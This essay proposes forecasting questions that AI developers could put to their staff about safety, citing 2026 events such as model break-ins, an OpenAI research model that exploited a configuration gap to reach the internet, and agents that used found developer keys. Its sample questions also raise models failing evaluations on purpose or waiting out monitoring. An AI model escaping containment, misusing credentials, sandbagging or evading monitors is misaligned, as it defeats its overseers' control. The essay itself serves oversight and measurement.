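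## A question set for staff at an AI developer

Employees of AI developers see evidence that outside panelists don't, such as unreleased models and unannounced incidents. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade in a reply agreeing with Coxon. A developer that wanted to know how many of its staff share these fears, and why, would need to ask more specific questions.

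### What staff say they are unsure about

Hubinger's figure would make a poor forecasting question even if someone could score it, because it is a lower bound, and beliefs of 11% and 90% both fit it. His next sentence, which Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, is more useful: "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Outside reviewers could read the company's plans in a year and judge whether that is still true.

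By Stanciuc's account, Coxon said that researchers at AI companies see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. That belief is partly testable and matters to decisions companies are already discussing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

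According to The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. A company could test this by asking a random half of its staff to sign their forecasts and letting the rest answer anonymously. If Coxon is right, the anonymous forecasts should be more pessimistic.

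Staff and outsiders also disagree about what the break-ins of summer 2026 meant. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) contrasts Coxon and Hubinger, who see early signs of catastrophe, with Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, who says the break-ins have generally been security incidents. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed its own operations, but by September it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Staff could forecast whether models will keep getting out of the company's test environments after it has secured them.

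### Surveys that already inform safety decisions

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because the model couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the matter, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). One employee never directly answered whether the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming such a replacement within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR assumed that Anthropic would revise its report to make this clear.

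Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its *System Card* of April 2026. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* records that one of them thought the model was already a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all research staff who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 27%.

The question about the next three months was already a forecast with a deadline. Anthropic could have scored the 16 respondents' answers when the three months were up, but only if it had defined a replacement precisely enough to recognise one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint about a survey of how much faster staff worked with Mythos, saying it was "mostly capturing vibes" and had no clear link to any particular measure of speed. Timing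 people on similar tasks with and without the model would provide such a measure.

### What Google's markets asked

Google has run two large internal prediction markets. Dan Schwarz, who built the later one, recounts their history in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. The earlier market, Prophit, opened in 2005 and covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives, such as the number of Gmail users at the end of the quarter. A third of its questions were just for fun, including one on the quality of a *Star Wars* film.

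Prophit worked partly because every employee could see the numbers they were forecasting. Someone in another department could look up last quarter's Gmail figure, bet on a trend, and check the result when the quarter ended without having to trust a judge. If only one team can see a number, everyone else has to guess, and the people who can forecast it well also decide how the question resolves.

Schwarz ran into this problem in about 2019 at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. He built a prototype market on safety measures, including the modelled chance of a collision during a particular manoeuvre. Different parts of Waymo had different access to the data and defined the measures differently. A vice-president told Schwarz that the forecasts would help divisions share these measures, which the vice-president's own division wanted to restrict. Schwarz found no manager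 willing to support the project. An AI developer's records of misbehaving models are probably more like Waymo's collision data than Gmail's user count, so a developer that wants good forecasts about them may first have to let more of its staff see the records.

Schwarz launched the later market, Gleangen, in April 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed a bet by late 2022. Its early questions were about vaccines and office reopenings. In 2022 it ran a contest on language models, with questions such as whether Google would add one to Gmail by the following spring. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Schwarz realised that executives would rather have known what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do. He concluded that forecasts about competitors avoid almost all the office politics that make forecasts about one's own company hard to use. Anthropic announced its own internal market in 2024.

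Both Google markets were somewhat too optimistic about Google, and people who sat near each other made similar bets. On a safety question, the optimism would make the risk look too low. The similarity means that a survey holds less information than its size suggests. If the errors of 18 respondents have a correlation of 0.2, their average is only as reliable as the average of

18 / (1 + 17 × 0.2) ≈ 4 independent people

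### Whether OpenAI's pauses would have counted

Staff can also forecast what their employer will do. In 2023 jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, asked Metaculus users whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do so before 2025 "because they detect dangerous capabilities". All three resolved "no". OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how hard the same headline would have been to apply later:

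| When | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason it gave | Would the headline fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Some research uses of its leading models | Its models' break-in at Hugging Face | Arguable |
| Disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | The break-in, and early signs of "Critical" cyber ability | Probably |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had reached the internet | Probably not |

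OpenAI did pause models in September, but the answer to the headline question also depends on why. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI blamed "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". On that account, OpenAI paused because its containment had failed, so a strict judge would answer "no", but a lenient one could answer "yes" on the grounds that finding and using the gap was itself a dangerous capability.

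The August pause fits better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites, as one reason for the pause, preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. But Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said only that it "cannot rule out" such an ability, which isn't the same as detecting it.

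People could also dispute the start date and the number of pauses. OpenAI dates the autumn pause from 20 September, but its statement at the time described stopping one training run and "subsequently" deciding to pause the rest. The public learned of the wider pause on about 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts the autumn pause as the second halt in three months, after one in July. According to OpenAI's August account, the July break-in led to an immediate halt to some uses, a two-week training pause and a delay to its largest planned run, so someone else could count three or four pauses.

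Another Metaculus question, which avoided the word "detect", asked whether one of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size "for safety reasons". In about October 2025, forecasters put the chance at 0.1%. OpenAI defined its September pause by the models' capability rather than the size of the run, so the pause might not have counted under this wording either. It would be clearer to ask whether a company will stop all training of its most capable model for at least seven days, and to ask about the reason separately.

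### Whether a company has a safety team

In February 2025, Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* (2024) showed forecasts of 63% for 2026, 40% for 2030 and 29% for 2036. The later figures can be lower only if each covers its own year, because the chance of something happening by 2036 can't be smaller than the chance of it happening by 2026.

The forecast depends heavily on how many companies count as leading. If each has an independent 10% chance of lacking a safety team, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three companies and 65% with ten. A forecaster could move between these figures by changing the number of companies counted, without learning anything about their behaviour.

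The word "team" is also ambiguous. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and moved its remaining members to other groups. OpenAI still had other safety staff, so this probably wouldn't count under the headline. A company could also avoid a "yes" by keeping two people with "safety" in their job titles, while a company that spread 200 safety researchers across its product groups might get a "yes".

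Questions about the power to intervene are better. According to its August post, OpenAI sends its most serious alerts to safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the flagged activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Employees could forecast how often those teams will pause activity for this reason over the next year.

### Six sample questions

Suppose a developer opens the following six questions to its research staff on 4 January 2027. "Yes" is the worrying answer to each. The first concerns an evaluation result:

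> By 31 December 2027, will the company's strongest model complete at least 20 of 40 sealed research tasks as well as a typical new researcher?

An outside evaluator writes the tasks, each about two days' work, and keeps them secret. Three recent hires attempt every task. The evaluator gives the same tasks to the company's strongest model, released or not, with its safeguards off. Graders then compare the results without knowing which came from the model, and the evaluator announces the answer by 31 January 2028. If the company refuses access, the question is void.

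A model could pass without being able to run a research programme, because someone else chose the tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A model could also pass by luck. One that would succeed on 45% of all such tasks has about a one-in-three chance of completing 20 or more out of 40, so the evaluator should publish the number of tasks completed as well as whether the model passed. The answer could also be "no" for a capable model that fails on purpose, or for one that completes only 15 tasks but does them so cheaply that thousands of copies already speed up the company's research.

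The incident question tries to separate Dinaburg's reading of the break-ins from Coxon's:

> Between 1 April and 30 June 2027, will a company model reach a computer it has no permission to use by getting past a control that had passed its latest security test?

The test must have taken place within the previous 90 days. An outside security firm with direct access to the logs examines every alert and a random sample of other sessions. It gives its answer on 30 June 2028, which leaves a year for late discoveries. If the company has skipped its tests, the question is void, because otherwise the company could guarantee a "no" by not testing.

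The rule excludes escapes through a control that someone had left off, but it would still count a model that got out through an unnoticed gap and read a public web page. In one of the summer's incidents, Condon reports, OpenAI agents found developer keys for an Education Department website and used them to collect only public information. The question could also resolve "No" if a model recognised the monitoring and waited, or if it tampered with systems it had permission to use. Staff would therefore learn more about containment than about what the model would do if it were not contained.

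For a company decision, employees can forecast something that outsiders would struggle even to observe:

> Before 1 January 2028, will the company release a model to its staff or the public while a written objection from its safety reviewers still stands?

An outside auditor reads the minutes of the reviews and answers the question by 31 March 2028. The reviewer must have objected that the model or its safeguards were not ready, so a missing signature doesn't count. Executives who overrule a reviewer might still be right. The more worrying failure is a "no" at a company where reviewers have learned not to put objections in writing, so the auditor should also interview some of them in private.

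Published documents would be easier to check, but they are weaker evidence of a company's willingness to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An auditor can easily confirm that such a document exists, but not that its argument is sound. A company's own risk rating has the same weakness. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" in 2026, citing its greater uncertainty after the incidents, but it decided both how to word the rating and when to change it.

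The conditional question takes up the belief that stopping would only hand the lead to somebody else:

> If the company stops training its most capable models for at least 30 days in a row, beginning before 1 July 2027, will a rival's public model outscore the company's best public model on 31 December 2027?

Staff answer twice, once assuming the company pauses and once assuming it doesn't, and the company voids the forecasts for whichever case doesn't occur. The rest resolve according to the public Epoch Capabilities Index, so anyone can check the result. The rules have to specify the public version because Anthropic also has an internal variant, and it had to correct its Mythos Preview system card a day after publication to distinguish the two.

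If the typical employee gives a 70% chance of losing the lead with a pause and 60% without one, the fear of losing it looks exaggerated. But the gap doesn't measure only the effect of pausing. A company may be more likely to pause when its newest model is alarmingly strong, and a strong model would make it harder to overtake whether or not it paused. A rival that took the lead might also be more careful, in which case "yes" would be good news. A rival could also keep a dangerous model for its own use and never appear on the public index.

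Hubinger's remark about the missing plan needs a panel:

> In December 2027, will at least four of seven outside reviewers find that the company lacks a credible written plan for aligning AI systems far more capable than people?

To be credible, a plan must specify its methods, what result would show that they were failing, and what the company would then stop doing. Staff elect three reviewers, the company picks three, and those six choose a seventh. All seven read the documents under a confidentiality agreement and vote by 31 December. Staff should also give their own verdict on the plan.

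Reviewers could vote "yes" about a company that has no such systems on the way and manages its current models well. They could also approve a plan that meets all three conditions but wouldn't work. Nobody has ever aligned a system of that kind, so the panel would be judging an argument rather than results. Even a sound plan would offer no protection if the company dropped it when a competitor got ahead.

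The long-dated question uses Hubinger's ten-year horizon but asks about an outcome that leaves people to score it:

> By 9 September 2036, will an event caused by AI have killed at least one million people within a single year?

A panel of five, with written rules for replacing members, decides how the question resolves by 9 September 2038, which gives investigators time to establish the cause. AI must have been necessary for most of the deaths. If 15% of staff leave each year, only about a fifth of those who answer in January 2027 will still be at the company in September 2036. The company could therefore pay a small prize each January for predicting the staff's median answer a year later, and send the final scores to former employees too. It would also ask each person for their probability of extinction, but offer no prize for that question.

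The question would resolve "yes" if commanders used AI-guided weapons to kill a million people in a war, even though such a war would reveal little about whether AI systems escape human control. If an AI system quietly gained control of governments without killing anyone, the question would still resolve "no". The yearly prize, like reciprocal scoring, would also reward agreement on a wrong answer.

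### When the employer holds the evidence

The company keeps the logs, decides who may read them and usually has a say in what outsiders publish. METR wrote its summary on Mythos 5.2 using access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the text before METR approved it. OpenAI employees can propose incidents for public disclosure, but EconoTimes reports that disagreements go to the company's Safety Advisory Group.

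Neither arrangement implies that anyone is hiding anything, but it affects what an employee should forecast. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious incident and a 60% chance that the company would let a "yes" stand, her best answer is

0.3 × 0.6 = 18%

A manager who reads 18% as the risk of an incident will underestimate that risk. Giving the outside resolver direct access to the logs removes most of this problem. A harsher rule would be to resolve the question "yes" whenever the company withholds evidence. The company would then have a strong reason to cooperate, but a "yes" might reflect only a dispute about trade secrets.

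Employees can also change the outcome they are forecasting, which once helped Google. Its internal prediction market, Prophit, gave a very low probability that the company would hire a senior executive on time, after the same objective had appeared in six successive quarters. According to Schwarz, a senior manager told a company meeting that he was shocked by the "lack of brown-nosing", and the executives then made the decisions they had been putting off and completed the hire on time. The people who had bet against the hire lost because their forecast had prompted the executives to act.

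Tradable contracts on safety incidents could give staff a financial reason to let one happen. An engineer who buys 1,000 "yes" contracts at 10 cents each, with each paying $1 if an incident happens, gains $900 if one does, and she may be the person who decides whether to fix a filter this week. The company shouldn't offer such contracts. It is safer to offer small prizes for forecasts, with none for people who can directly cause or prevent the outcome. The company should still collect those people's forecasts, since they often know the most.

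Secrecy limits what the questions can mention. Asking whether an unannounced model will pass a hacking test tells every reader that the model exists. Markets also reveal what traders know, and *A Manifold Market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how people with inside knowledge revealed a 2023 public warning before its release. Companies also have reason to worry that staff will use confidential information to bet on outside markets. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, American authorities charged a Google software engineer with fraud in May 2026 over bets that allegedly drew on confidential search data. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on a single OpenAI release reached nearly $10 million in a week and that companies are rushing to prevent such insider betting.

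Even an average can expose someone. If ten people's answers average 12% and the average rises to 15% when an eleventh person replies, her answer was

11 × 15% − 10 × 12% = 45%

Anyone who knows who answered last now knows her forecast. Publishing results only once a month, and only for groups of at least 20, would make individual answers much harder to infer. Executives should also have no access to individual answers. Otherwise, staff will soon make their anonymous forecasts sound sensible, like the ones Coxon complained about.

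Finally, managers may try to improve a number once people forecast it. A team responsible for the number of serious alerts can reduce it by making models safer or by raising the monitor's alert threshold. Sealed tasks help with evaluations because nobody can train a model on tasks they haven't seen. For incidents, the outside resolver could prepare five measures and draw one at random after the period ends. Manipulating any single measure would then have only a one-in-five chance of affecting the result, while making the models safer should improve all five.
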